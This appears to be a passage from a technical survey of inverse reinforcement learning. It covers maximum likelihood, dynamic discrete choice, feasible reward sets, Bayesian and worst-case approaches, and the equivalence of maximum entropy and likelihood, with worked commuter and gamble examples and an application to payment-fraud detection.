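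The researchers tested the method on the PR2, a two-armed robot that people taught by guiding its arm 25 to 30 times for each task. The robot put a plate into a dish rack in every trial, but never succeeded with Boularias and colleagues' relative-entropy method. It had cracked a plate when using an earlier cost function that the researchers wrote by hand. When pouring almonds from one cup into another, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 10% for relative entropy. It never succeeded at pouring when a simpler cost function replaced the network.

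These rates are for the policy that the robot learned together with the cost function. When Finn and colleagues kept only the cost function and trained a new policy on it, the success rate stayed at 100% for placing the plate but fell to 34% for pouring. The cost function learned by maximum likelihood was a useful guide to behaviour near the demonstrations, but for pouring it was often not enough by itself.

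### The same model in economics

Economists have estimated rewards by maximum likelihood since the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. John Rust used this approach in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces its engines, and others have used it to study how workers choose between job offers. In these models the agent never makes a mistake. Each action $a$ brings the reward $r(s,a)$ plus a private shock $\varepsilon_a$, which the agent sees but the economist does not, so a choice that looks bad to the economist is explained by the shock.

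If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this model gives the same predictions as soft optimality. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves it in three steps, for independent shocks with a mean of zero and a scale of one:

1. The agent picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon_a$. For Gumbel shocks, the probability that action $a$ wins is $e^{Q(s,a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$.
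2. Before the agent sees the shocks, the expected value of the winning action is $V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$.
3. Since $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, these are exactly the soft Bellman equations.

We cannot distinguish the two models with any amount of data on states and actions, but they describe the agent very differently. The cautious agent in the earlier gambling example took the gamble 27% of the time. In the soft-optimal model, this was randomness in its behaviour, whereas in the economists' model the gamble was the better choice on those occasions.

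In Rust's estimator, an outer loop searches for the reward parameters with the highest likelihood, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for each candidate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that with a linear reward this is the same method as maximum causal entropy, which machine-learning researchers developed separately. The inner loop requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Six variables with ten possible values each give a million states.

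In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. Under the softmax rule, the difference between two action values equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a company replaces engines of a certain age 10% of the time, the value of replacing one is about 2.2 lower than the value of keeping it, since $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$. Hotz and Miller therefore estimate the choice probabilities first, directly from the records, and use them to predict how the agent will behave later. Each step of the search for the reward then requires a matrix multiplication instead of solving a new planning problem, as Sanghvi and colleagues explain. However, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the reward, which is a serious problem in states with few records.

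Víctor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by repeating the procedure. Each round replaces the estimated choice probabilities with those that follow from the latest reward. If the first estimate is close enough to the truth, the rounds converge to Rust's answer.

These estimators all need the transition probabilities, which are hard to learn when there are many state variables. In 2025, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues proposed a method that learns directly from recorded transitions. Its objective combines the likelihood with a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equation. Each record shows only one of the possible next states, so a simple squared penalty would be biased by $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. More data does not remove this bias, so the method corrects for it.

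None of these improvements removes the ambiguity from potential shaping. Economists usually choose among the shaped rewards by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in each state, such as replacing the engine. Suppose this "anchor" action $a_s$ has a reward of zero. Then

$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_s] - \log \pi(a_s \mid s).$$

This equation has a single solution for $V$, and $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$ then gives the reward of every other action. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it does not limit the behaviour that the model can explain. But the demonstrations cannot confirm the anchor's value, and a different value would give different rewards.

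### Whole routes or single turns

Ziebart and colleagues objected that a Boltzmann-rational model favours routes with fewer branches. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, the model assigns half the trips to the one route that shares no street with the others. Researchers call this label bias, a term from the analysis of text sequences.

The bias also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose drivers choose among whole routes and take each of the three roads on a third of their trips. At the first junction, they take the separate road a third of the time and the shared street two thirds of the time. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational learner infers that the reward of the separate road is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, lower than that of the others, though all three are equally good.

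The opposite error is just as large. If drivers decide one junction at a time, half of them take the separate road, and a learner that models whole routes assigns this road a value 0.69 higher than the others. Ratia and colleagues reply that whether a learner should reproduce the best actions or the distribution over paths depends on the task. In the Pittsburgh taxi data, the whole-route model predicted routes better, which suggests that experienced drivers plan beyond the next junction. The junction-by-junction model might fit a visitor following road signs.

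The objection does not apply to every likelihood that is a product of action probabilities. A soft-optimal driver also chooses one turn at a time, but the value of the shared street includes a bonus of $\log 2$ for the later choice. The driver therefore takes the shared street on two thirds of trips and each road on one third. The bias comes from using optimal action values, which do not depend on how many good options lie ahead.

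### Reconstructing payment fraud

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) infers fraudsters' preferences from their payment records, then generates new examples of fraud to train a detector. The state is the history of payments and their results. An action is the next payment, including the card, the device, the amount and the waiting time. There are too many possible payments to list, so at each step the policy chooses from 64 candidates, of which 48 follow patterns in the records and 16 are more exploratory.

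He and colleagues' stated aim is to maximise the likelihood of the recorded payments. In practice, they alternate between improving the policy and raising the weights of features that appear more often in the real fraudsters' payments than in the policy's. While the policy's payments are fixed, any remaining difference in a feature would push its weight towards infinity. A penalty on large weights and a fixed limit on each weight prevent this, so the size of the learned weights depends partly on those two settings.

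The data came from Ant International, a payment company, and covered about 1.29 million users. The main measure was the share of fraud that a detector catches in the 2% of payments it ranks as riskiest. Adding the generated examples raised this share by 1.62 percentage points for the company's own detector. Repeating real examples of fraud raised it by 1.09 points, and adding examples from behavioural cloning lowered it by 0.36. The generated examples did not improve this measure for a simpler detector based on decision trees.

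In a 30-day trial on live payments, two detectors caught 3.19 and 2.84 percentage points more of the fraud within the riskiest 2% of payments. The company detected 393 more fraudulent payments and avoided $9,738 in losses. These results support using the generated examples, but the trial did not test whether the weights describe what the fraudsters wanted.

The weights led analysts to a recognisable tactic. After a rejection, the fraudster quickly tries the same amount on other cards and then repeats this with a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of the histories that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment.

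## Keeping the whole set of rewards, or averaging over it

Feature matching, maximum entropy and maximum likelihood each return one answer, which depends partly on settings that cannot be confirmed from the demonstrations, such as a penalty on large weights or the reward of an anchor action. Some researchers conclude that fitting the data is not enough reason to choose any single reward, so they keep every reward that fits or average over all of them.

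### The feasible reward set as an object to estimate

Ng and Russell's inequality tests whether a given reward makes the expert's behaviour optimal. In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi, Concetti and Restelli gave a formula that generates all such rewards. When the expert visits every state, a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] + A(s,a).$$

$V$ can assign any number to each state, and its two terms are a potential shaping with $\Phi = -V$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the change in value from taking action $a$ once and then acting optimally. It is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be zero or any negative number for the others.

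*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the corresponding formulas for noisy demonstrators, whose action probabilities determine $A$ completely. For a soft-optimal expert, $A(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the entropy bonus and $V$ is now the soft value. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, $A(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\max_b \pi_E(b \mid s)}$. With 100 states and five actions, the feasible set has 500 dimensions under exact optimality but 100 under either noisy model.

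In practice, the learner has to estimate the set from samples. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) measure the distance from each reward in the true and estimated sets to the closest reward in the other set, and define the error as the largest of these distances. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and are otherwise unrestricted, a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small error in the set.

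This stability can disappear when the designer restricts the rewards further. Suppose a demonstrator presses a button that leads to state X with probability 0.501 and otherwise to state Y, although another button gives even odds. If rewards depend only on the state, the demonstrator must value X at least as much as Y. A learner that estimates the probability as 0.499 infers the reverse. The true set contains a reward of 1 for X and −1 for Y, while the closest reward in the estimated set gives both states 0. The error is therefore at least 1, however close the estimate comes to 0.5 from below. Metelli and colleagues give an example of this kind, and show that requiring a minimum gap between the best and second-best actions can leave the estimated set empty.

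They also prove how much data the unrestricted problem needs. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the hardest cases require on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big)$$

samples to bring the error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. When the second $S$ dominates the bracket, doubling the number of states quadruples the data.

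This result assumes that the learner can query any state and action, which is impossible with a fixed set of recordings. *Offline Inverse RL* therefore estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes these as the tightest that a learner can estimate from such data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends feasible sets to imperfect demonstrators.

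### A probability for every reward

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assigns probabilities to the rewards in a feasible set, which the set alone does not rank. In the paper's opening example, an expert keeps returning to a state where the best action leads at random back to that state or to one of two others. The expert might value any of the three states, so choosing a single reward function would hide the uncertainty.

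The method starts with a prior $P(R)$, which describes how plausible each reward is before anyone sees the demonstrations. It then updates the prior with the likelihood of a Boltzmann-rational expert's choices:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \pi_R(a \mid s).$$

The result is the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards, and a Laplace prior, peaked sharply at zero, when most states probably have negligible rewards. They prove that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. The penalty that Ng and Russell called a heuristic is therefore equivalent to a prior belief that most states have negligible rewards.

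The most probable reward can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks, so Ramachandran and Amir prefer its mean. No simple formula gives the mean, and they estimate it with a random walk:

1. Pick a random reward from a grid of possible rewards and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed reward, and update it if not.
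4. Move to the proposed reward with a probability that depends on how its posterior compares with the current one, then return to step 2.

The average of the rewards visited by the random walk approximates the posterior mean. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that, for $N$ states and a uniform prior, about $N^2$ steps are enough if the cap on rewards shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The paper treats this condition as harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. But smaller rewards also make a Boltzmann-rational expert's choices more random, so the proof applies to less reliable experts as $N$ grows.

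In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's solution and led to better policies. The experts were a reinforcement learner stopped before it had finished learning and a planner with a limited horizon. Using imperfect experts favoured the Bayesian method, since Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes the expert makes no mistakes.

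### Best case, worst case and average case

The choice among feasible rewards matters most when the learner moves to a new environment. Let $J'(\pi; r)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ there, and let

$$L(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} J'(\pi'; r) - J'(\pi; r)$$

be the loss from using $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward. The true reward is unknown, so the learner has to minimise something else. Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods by what they minimise over the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$:

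$$\text{best case: } \min_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{F}} L(\pi, r)$$

$$\text{worst case: } \min_\pi \max_{r \in \mathcal{F} \cap \mathcal{C}} L(\pi, r)$$

$$\text{average case: } \min_\pi \int_{\mathcal{F}} w(r)\, L(\pi, r)\, dr$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the cube of rewards with all entries between −1 and 1, and $w$ weights each reward, like a prior.

A best-case method picks any feasible reward and uses its optimal policy, which is right if that reward happens to be the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli put maximum entropy and guided cost learning in this group, and call the approach overly optimistic. Under exact optimality, the best-case formula rules out no policy, because the zero reward is feasible and gives every policy zero loss. "Overly optimistic" is a little harsh for methods that choose their reward by a definite rule, but such rules seldom take the new environment into account.

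A worst-case method guards against the most damaging feasible reward. Without the cube, the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy, because scaling up a feasible reward also scales up the loss. Lazzati and Metelli object that the cube may introduce its own bias, that the method can be too cautious, and that the maximisation is hard to compute.

The methods differ when, for example, a commuter has always taken road 1 over roads 2 and 3, and road 1 then closes. The rewards (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) both fit the old behaviour, and a best-case method takes road 2 if it picked the first reward and road 3 if it picked the second. Always taking road 2 can lose as much as 2, if the true reward is (1, −1, 1). Tossing a coin between the two roads has an expected loss of at most 1, so the worst-case method does that. An average-case method with equal weights rates the two roads equally.

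The same researchers had earlier defended the worst-case approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). They argue that someone who knows only that the true reward is in the set has no basis for a prior. The worst-case loss also provides a guarantee, which arbitrary selection does not. They note that many imitation methods already take this approach, and Abbeel and Ng's bound is of the same kind because it holds for every admissible reward. When the output must be a reward, the one with the smallest worst-case loss may lie outside the feasible set.

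### A uniform prior that favours some policies

Average-case methods need a prior, and Lazzati and Metelli show that even the uniform prior over the cube makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. In their example, an agent in state 1 can stay or move to state 2, where both of its actions keep it there. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would make each optimal with probability 1/4.

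When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the only rewards that matter are those the agent can collect forever. State 1 has one such reward and state 2 has two. Staying in state 1 is best only if its reward is the largest of three independent draws, which has probability 1/3. The two policies that stay split this probability equally, so each gets 1/6, while each policy that leaves gets 1/3. Under this prior, an expert is more likely to move to states with more options.

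Their replacement is uniform over rewards whose values and advantages, rather than the rewards themselves, lie within fixed bounds. Under exact optimality, it requires

$$|V(s)| \le C_1 k_\pi, \qquad |A(s,a)| \le C_2, \qquad k_\pi = |\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)|^{-1/S},$$

where $\pi$ is the optimal policy for the reward and $P_\pi$ is its transition matrix. The factor $k_\pi$ is needed because converting values and advantages into rewards multiplies volumes by $|\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)|$, which differs between policies. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the determinant is 0.01 for a policy that stays in state 1 and 0.1 for one that leaves. The bound on $V$ is therefore $10\,C_1$ for the first and about $3.2\,C_1$ for the second. This makes the volume $(2C_1)^S C_2^{S(A-1)}$ for every deterministic policy. Similar bounds give equal weight to noisy policies, as long as no action's probability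 is too small.

Whether a uniform prior over the cube is biased depends on whether the prior should be neutral about rewards or about policies. If rewards really were uniform, experts who leave state 1 would be more common, and a prior that ignored this would be wrong. Giving every policy equal weight also makes the prior depend on how the designer lists the actions. For example, adding a second, identical button for leaving state 1 would raise the share of policies that leave from one half to two thirds.

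The new prior also depends on the environment where the expert acted, and Lazzati and Metelli show that it can be biased in a different environment. They use it as a mathematical tool for finding a compromise between the best and worst cases, and do not claim that experts' rewards follow it.

### Planning with the mean reward

The average-case objective seems to require a separate planning problem for every feasible reward. Ramachandran and Amir had already shown that one is enough, and the argument takes three steps:

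1. The average loss is the average of $\max_{\pi'} J'(\pi'; r)$ minus the average of $J'(\pi; r)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, so minimising the loss means maximising the second part.
2. For a fixed policy, $J'(\pi; r) = \sum_{s,a} \rho'_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, where $\rho'_\pi$ is the occupancy measure in the new environment. This is linear in the reward.
3. The average of a linear function is the function of the average. The learner therefore maximises $J'(\pi; \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward under the weights $w$.

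The drawback of this equivalence is that only the mean matters. A policy that is slightly better on average is chosen even if it would be disastrous under some feasible rewards.

With the new prior, Lazzati and Metelli find the mean, or centroid, without sampling. In the formula for feasible rewards, $V(s)$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero and the shaping terms vanish, leaving only the average advantage. Under exact optimality, this is zero for the expert's action and $-C_2/2$ for every other action. Rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0. In an unvisited state, the expert might have chosen any of the $A$ actions, so each gets $1/A$. Under the noisy models, the expert's action probabilities already fix the advantage.

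The table applies these formulas to a commuter who takes three roads from the same junction with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Behaviour model | Mean reward in a visited state | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 otherwise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft-optimal | $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ | −0.36 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log\big(\pi_E(a \mid s)/\max_b \pi_E(b \mid s)\big)$ | 0 | −1.25 | −1.95 |

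The formula for exact optimality assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives 1 to every recorded action, which is reasonable here because an optimal commuter who uses all three roads must be indifferent between them. Under the noisy models, the commuter prefers road 1 to the other two.

The two noisy models give the same differences in reward between roads, but they can lead to different behaviour when there are several junctions. Under the soft-optimal model, the highest reward is −0.36 at the first junction and −1.10 at a junction where the commuter takes each road a third of the time. A planner using the soft-optimal rewards therefore prefers junctions where the expert was decisive. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the highest reward is zero at both junctions.

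None of the formulas contains the transition probabilities, so the learner can compute the mean reward from recorded trajectories alone. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner needs about $\log(n/\delta)/p$ trajectories, where $n$ is the number of states the expert visits, $p$ is the chance that a trajectory reaches the rarest of them, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With 20 states, a 10% chance of reaching the rarest and 95% confidence, 60 trajectories are enough, provided each has at least as many steps as the environment has states.

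The noisy models need more data because the logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate. An action that never appears in the records would get a reward of minus infinity, so the algorithm sets a minimum probability. The simulations used a minimum of one in a million, which gives a reward of about −14. The analyst's choice of minimum determines how strongly the learner avoids such actions.

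### Replaying the expert's actions

Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on 10 × 10 grids where the agent could move in four directions or stay still. In the new environment they reversed the controls, so the action "left" moved the agent right. One expert had moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The learner's policy tended to replay the expert's actions. It resembled the policy whose occupancy measure in the new grid was closest to the expert's in the old one, though it treated all visited states as equally important. A policy from a randomly chosen feasible reward bore little relation to the expert's.

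The effect of the mean reward depends on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. In one example, an expert moves four cells right across the middle of the grid and then stays there. In each cell on this path, the expert's action earns 1 and any other action earns 0. Every action off the path earns 0.2. With reversed controls, an agent in the first cell that presses "right" earns 1 but moves left, off the path. At $\gamma = 0.7$, its best plan is to press "right", press "left" to come back, and repeat forever. This earns 2.24, compared with 0.80 for going to the cell where the expert stopped and staying there. At $\gamma = 0.95$, going to that cell and staying earns 16.3, compared with 12.2 for moving back and forth.

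With complete data, the agent keeps replaying the expert's choices and does not adapt to the new controls. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the expert visited every state and the new environment has no extra constraints, an agent that plans with the Boltzmann-rational mean always picks one of the expert's favourite actions, even if those actions now have different effects. The same is true of the exact-optimality mean if the expert is deterministic.

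Whether this is desirable depends on what the expert cares about. A pianist who plays certain notes for their own sake should play the same notes in a different hall, but a driver who turns left to get home should turn right if someone has reversed the steering. Demonstrations in one environment may not show whether the expert values the actions themselves or where they lead, and averaging $V$ to zero removes the part of the reward that could describe where the expert wants to be.

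The result would reverse if rewards could depend only on the state. In the two-state world described earlier, the demonstrator switches to state 2 and stays there. A uniform prior between −1 and 1 on each state's reward then gives a mean of −1/3 for state 1 and 1/3 for state 2, so the agent still goes to state 2 when the two buttons are reversed. Lazzati and Metelli's mean instead gives 1 for pressing "switch" in state 1. After the reversal, that button keeps the agent in state 1, where it can collect a reward of 1 at every step. The replay therefore comes from allowing rewards for actions and treating all states as equally valuable on average, not from averaging itself.

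The simulations included no true reward, so they show how the learner behaves but not whether it does well. Lazzati and Metelli call for broader tests. They also note that Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine had already found that the soft-optimal version, $\log \pi_E$, can fail in new environments.

### The case for choosing one reward

Defenders of a single reward can reply that the feasible set is unbounded, so any average needs a boundary that does not come from the data. This is a good objection to the cube but a weaker one to the new prior, whose constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ disappear when the mean is rescaled. But the shape of the boundary still matters. If the prior allowed higher values near a suspected goal, $V$ would no longer average to zero and the learner would be drawn towards that goal.

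The objection that the results depend on the prior is harder to answer. Changing from action rewards to state rewards reversed the agent's behaviour in the two-state world, even though both fit the demonstrations. A prior at least makes the assumption explicit, whereas a penalty on weights can have the same effect without anyone describing it as a belief.

Posteriors also take a lot of computation, since the random walk has to update the optimal policy as the reward changes. The closed forms avoid this, but they work only for one family of priors and in environments small enough to list every state.

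Someone eventually has to deploy a policy, but Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantees for the feasible set relate to a reward chosen by a particular criterion. Averaging does select a reward. Before rescaling, the soft-optimal mean is the feasible reward with $V = 0$ in every state. Economists make a similar choice when they set the reward of an anchor action to zero.

The set is more useful for deciding whether it matters which reward is selected. Lazzati and Metelli compute the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve and use it to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. For the commuter who always took road 1, this loss is 1 after the road closes, so it would be worth asking which of the other roads the commuter prefers. For a soft-optimal commuter who took the roads 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the loss is zero, because every feasible reward ranks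 road 2 above road 3.

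## When the three criteria give the same answer

The choice of criterion sometimes makes no difference to a learner that has to settle on one reward. Maximising entropy subject to matched features is the same problem as maximising likelihood if the likelihood comes from a noisy behaviour model with the same features and every action has only one possible outcome. Ziebart and colleagues stated this in 2008 and credited it to Jaynes. If either condition fails, the criteria can lead to very different conclusions from the same demonstrations.

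### Why entropy and likelihood agree

The maximum-entropy derivation gave one distribution, $P_\theta(\tau) = \exp(\theta^\top f(\tau))/Z(\theta)$, for each weight vector $\theta$. Together, these distributions are called the exponential family defined by the features. As before, $f(\tau)$ is the vector of feature totals for trajectory $\tau$, and $\tilde f$ is the average of these vectors over the demonstrations.

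Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, derives the same family without multipliers. A similarly short argument also brings in the likelihood:

1. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is $\ell(\theta) = \theta^\top \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. It depends on the demonstrations only through their average features.
2. Let $P$ be any distribution that matches those features. Since $\log P_\theta(\tau)$ is linear in $f(\tau)$, its average under $P$ is also $\ell(\theta)$.
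3. Minus that average is the entropy of $P$ plus the relative entropy from $P$ to $P_\theta$:

$$H(P) + \sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{P_\theta(\tau)} = -\ell(\theta).$$

Relative entropy is never negative, so no matching distribution can have an entropy above $-\ell(\theta)$, whatever $\theta$ is. Suppose that some member of the family matches the features. Its relative entropy to itself is zero, so its entropy equals its own $-\ell(\theta)$. It therefore has the highest entropy of all matching distributions and the highest likelihood of all members of the family. *A Tutorial on the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm* states this result as a theorem that a distribution in both the matching set and the exponential family is the unique solution to both problems.

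Strimmer's derivation also covers entropy relative to a base distribution, so the relative-entropy method of Boularias and colleagues is also a maximum-likelihood method. In the family it fits, a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the base distribution times its exponentiated reward.

### Three routes and ten trips

A commuter can take route A, which is all motorway, route B, which is all back roads, or route C, which is half of each. The features are the shares of motorway and back road, so the routes have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). In ten recorded trips, the commuter takes A seven times, B twice and C once. The average features are (0.75, 0.25).

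Feature matching alone leaves one number free. If $c$ is the probability of C, then A must have probability $0.75 - c/2$ and B must have $0.25 - c/2$, and any $c$ from 0 to 0.5 will do. The value that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reaches depends on where it starts. It ends with a mixture of 75% A and 25% B if it starts from route B, and 50% A and 50% C if it starts from route C.

In the exponential family, C's reward is halfway between the rewards of A and B, so its probability is the geometric mean of theirs. Combining this with the matching condition gives

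$$c^2 = (0.75 - c/2)(0.25 - c/2), \qquad c \approx 0.268.$$

The probabilities of A and B are then about 0.616 and 0.116. The motorway's weight exceeds the back road's by $\log(0.616/0.116) \approx 1.67$. Only this difference matters, because the two features always add up to 1. In the table, we check the identity from the proof for four distributions that match the features.

| A | B | C | Entropy | Relative entropy to the exponential-family solution | Sum |
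|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.562 | 0.339 | 0.901 |
| 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.802 | 0.099 | 0.901 |
| 0.616 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.901 | 0.000 | 0.901 |
| 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.208 | 0.901 |

The third row has the most entropy. It also gives the recorded trips a log-likelihood of −0.901 per route, the highest that any weights on these features can reach.

Neither criterion reproduces the recorded frequencies in the second row. Both predict route C on 27% of trips, although the commuter took it once in ten. A commuter who split ten trips 6, 1 and 3 across the routes, or 5, 0 and 5, would have the same average features and receive the same weights, because the likelihood here depends on the trips only through these averages.

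With a separate weight for each route, both criteria give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the log-likelihood rises to −0.802 per route. This makes the ten trips about 2.7 times as probable as before but adds one free parameter. The answer therefore depends on the list of features, not on whether we maximize entropy or likelihood.

The inferred weights also depend on the behaviour model. An exactly optimal commuter who preferred motorways would always take A, and one who preferred back roads would always take B, so neither would match the average of (0.75, 0.25). Only a commuter who was indifferent between the two kinds of road could match it, because all three routes would then be equally good. The same ten trips therefore imply a weight difference of zero under exact optimality and 1.67 under the noisy model.

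### Perfectly consistent trips and approximate matching

The equivalence fails for a commuter who always takes A. The only matching distribution then assigns probability 1 to A, so it is the maximum-entropy solution, but the likelihood has no maximum, as with any perfectly consistent demonstrator. In general, the two solutions coincide when the constraints do not force any outcome to have zero probability (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024).

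The equivalence does extend to the approximate matching mentioned earlier. If the learner may miss each feature average by up to $\epsilon$, the corresponding likelihood problem is to maximise

$$\ell(\theta) - \epsilon \sum_i |\theta_i|.$$

With a tolerance of 0.05, the model's features move from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.70, 0.30), the most even pair allowed, and the weight difference falls from 1.67 to 1.28. *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables* (2019) proves a similar result when the tolerance applies to a matrix of features. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) penalizes the mismatch instead of setting a fixed tolerance, and this penalty becomes a penalty on the squared weights.

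A penalty on weights is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, because it can be interpreted in terms of the data. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire in which the penalty on each weight reflects the uncertainty in the corresponding feature's average. Setting penalties this way requires an estimate of the sampling error, but not a guess about how large the weights should be.

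The link to feature matching is weaker for a neural-network reward, which has no fixed features to match. Gleave and Toyer report that maximum likelihood still applies and seems to work well in practice, but that the maximum-entropy justification no longer holds. Discounting causes a smaller problem, because to make maximum likelihood and maximum entropy agree when $\gamma < 1$, Gleave and Toyer have to raise the probability of the action at step $t$ to the power $\gamma^t$, and the results no longer add up to 1.

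### Luck in the demonstrations

The commuter makes one choice, and its outcome is certain. For longer decision problems with chance events, the usual claim is that maximum causal entropy and maximum likelihood still give the same answer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues this on the grounds that the features match at the weights that maximise the likelihood. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two optimisation problems have the same gradient, but they warn that the proof needs transitions in the data to occur exactly as often as the true probabilities imply. A finite set of demonstrations rarely meets this condition.

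Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens when it doesn't. They compare maximum likelihood for a soft-optimal demonstrator with a min-max objective, which underlies both maximum causal entropy and GAIL. For $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps, the objective is

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda H(\pi) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(s_t^i,a_t^i),$$

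where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy and $\lambda$ is its weight. The inner maximum, which they call $J^*(r)$, is what a soft-optimal agent can achieve under reward $r$. The learner looks for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of it. With a linear reward and no limit on the weights, any minimum is at weights whose soft-optimal policy matches the average features of the demonstrations.

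Their proof follows one trajectory:

1. For a soft-optimal policy, the soft Bellman equations give $\lambda\log\pi_r(a_t \mid s_t) = r_t(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t] - V_t(s_t)$.
2. Add these equations over all steps and reverse the sign. The left side becomes $\lambda$ times the negative log-likelihood of the trajectory.
3. On the right, add and subtract the value of each state that the demonstrator actually reached. Most of the values cancel in pairs, which leaves

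$$-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^T \log\pi_r(a_t \mid s_t) = \Big[J^*(r) - \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t]\Big).$$

The expression in square brackets is the min-max loss. The last sum measures luck by comparing, at each step, the value of the state the demonstrator reached with its expected value. The $t=0$ term does the same for the starting state.

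With unlimited data, luck averages out to zero, so the two objectives differ only by the factor $\lambda$ and the same reward minimizes both. This also holds for any finite set of demonstrations if the starting state and the outcome of every action are certain, because no trajectory then involves luck. With finite data and some randomness, the luck term remains and changes with the reward, so the two objectives can have different minima.

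The difference can be large, as in the earlier gamble. Suppose a demonstrator faces that choice ten times, taking the safe payment of 1 seven times and the gamble, which pays 3 or −3, three times. The only feature is the payment, and $\lambda = 1$.

| Gambles won | Average payment | Weight on pay, maximum likelihood | Weight on pay, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.85 | falls without limit |
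| 1 | 0.4 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.85 | grows without limit |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.85 | grows without limit |

Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, so its weight is $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$ in every row. The min-max objective must match the average payment, which depends on how the gambles turned out. With one win in three, its weight implies that the demonstrator dislikes money.

In a 2008 footnote, Ziebart and colleagues suggest removing the variation in the feature averages that comes from chance events. The learner first fits the model to the observed averages, then runs the resulting policy in the known environment to get better averages, and repeats. They warn that the log-likelihood behind this procedure is not convex, so the learner may get stuck in a local optimum.

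Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same difficulty affects maximum likelihood for soft-optimal demonstrators. The min-max loss is always convex in the reward, because it is the maximum of functions that are each linear in the reward plus a constant. Adding the luck term can make the loss non-convex.

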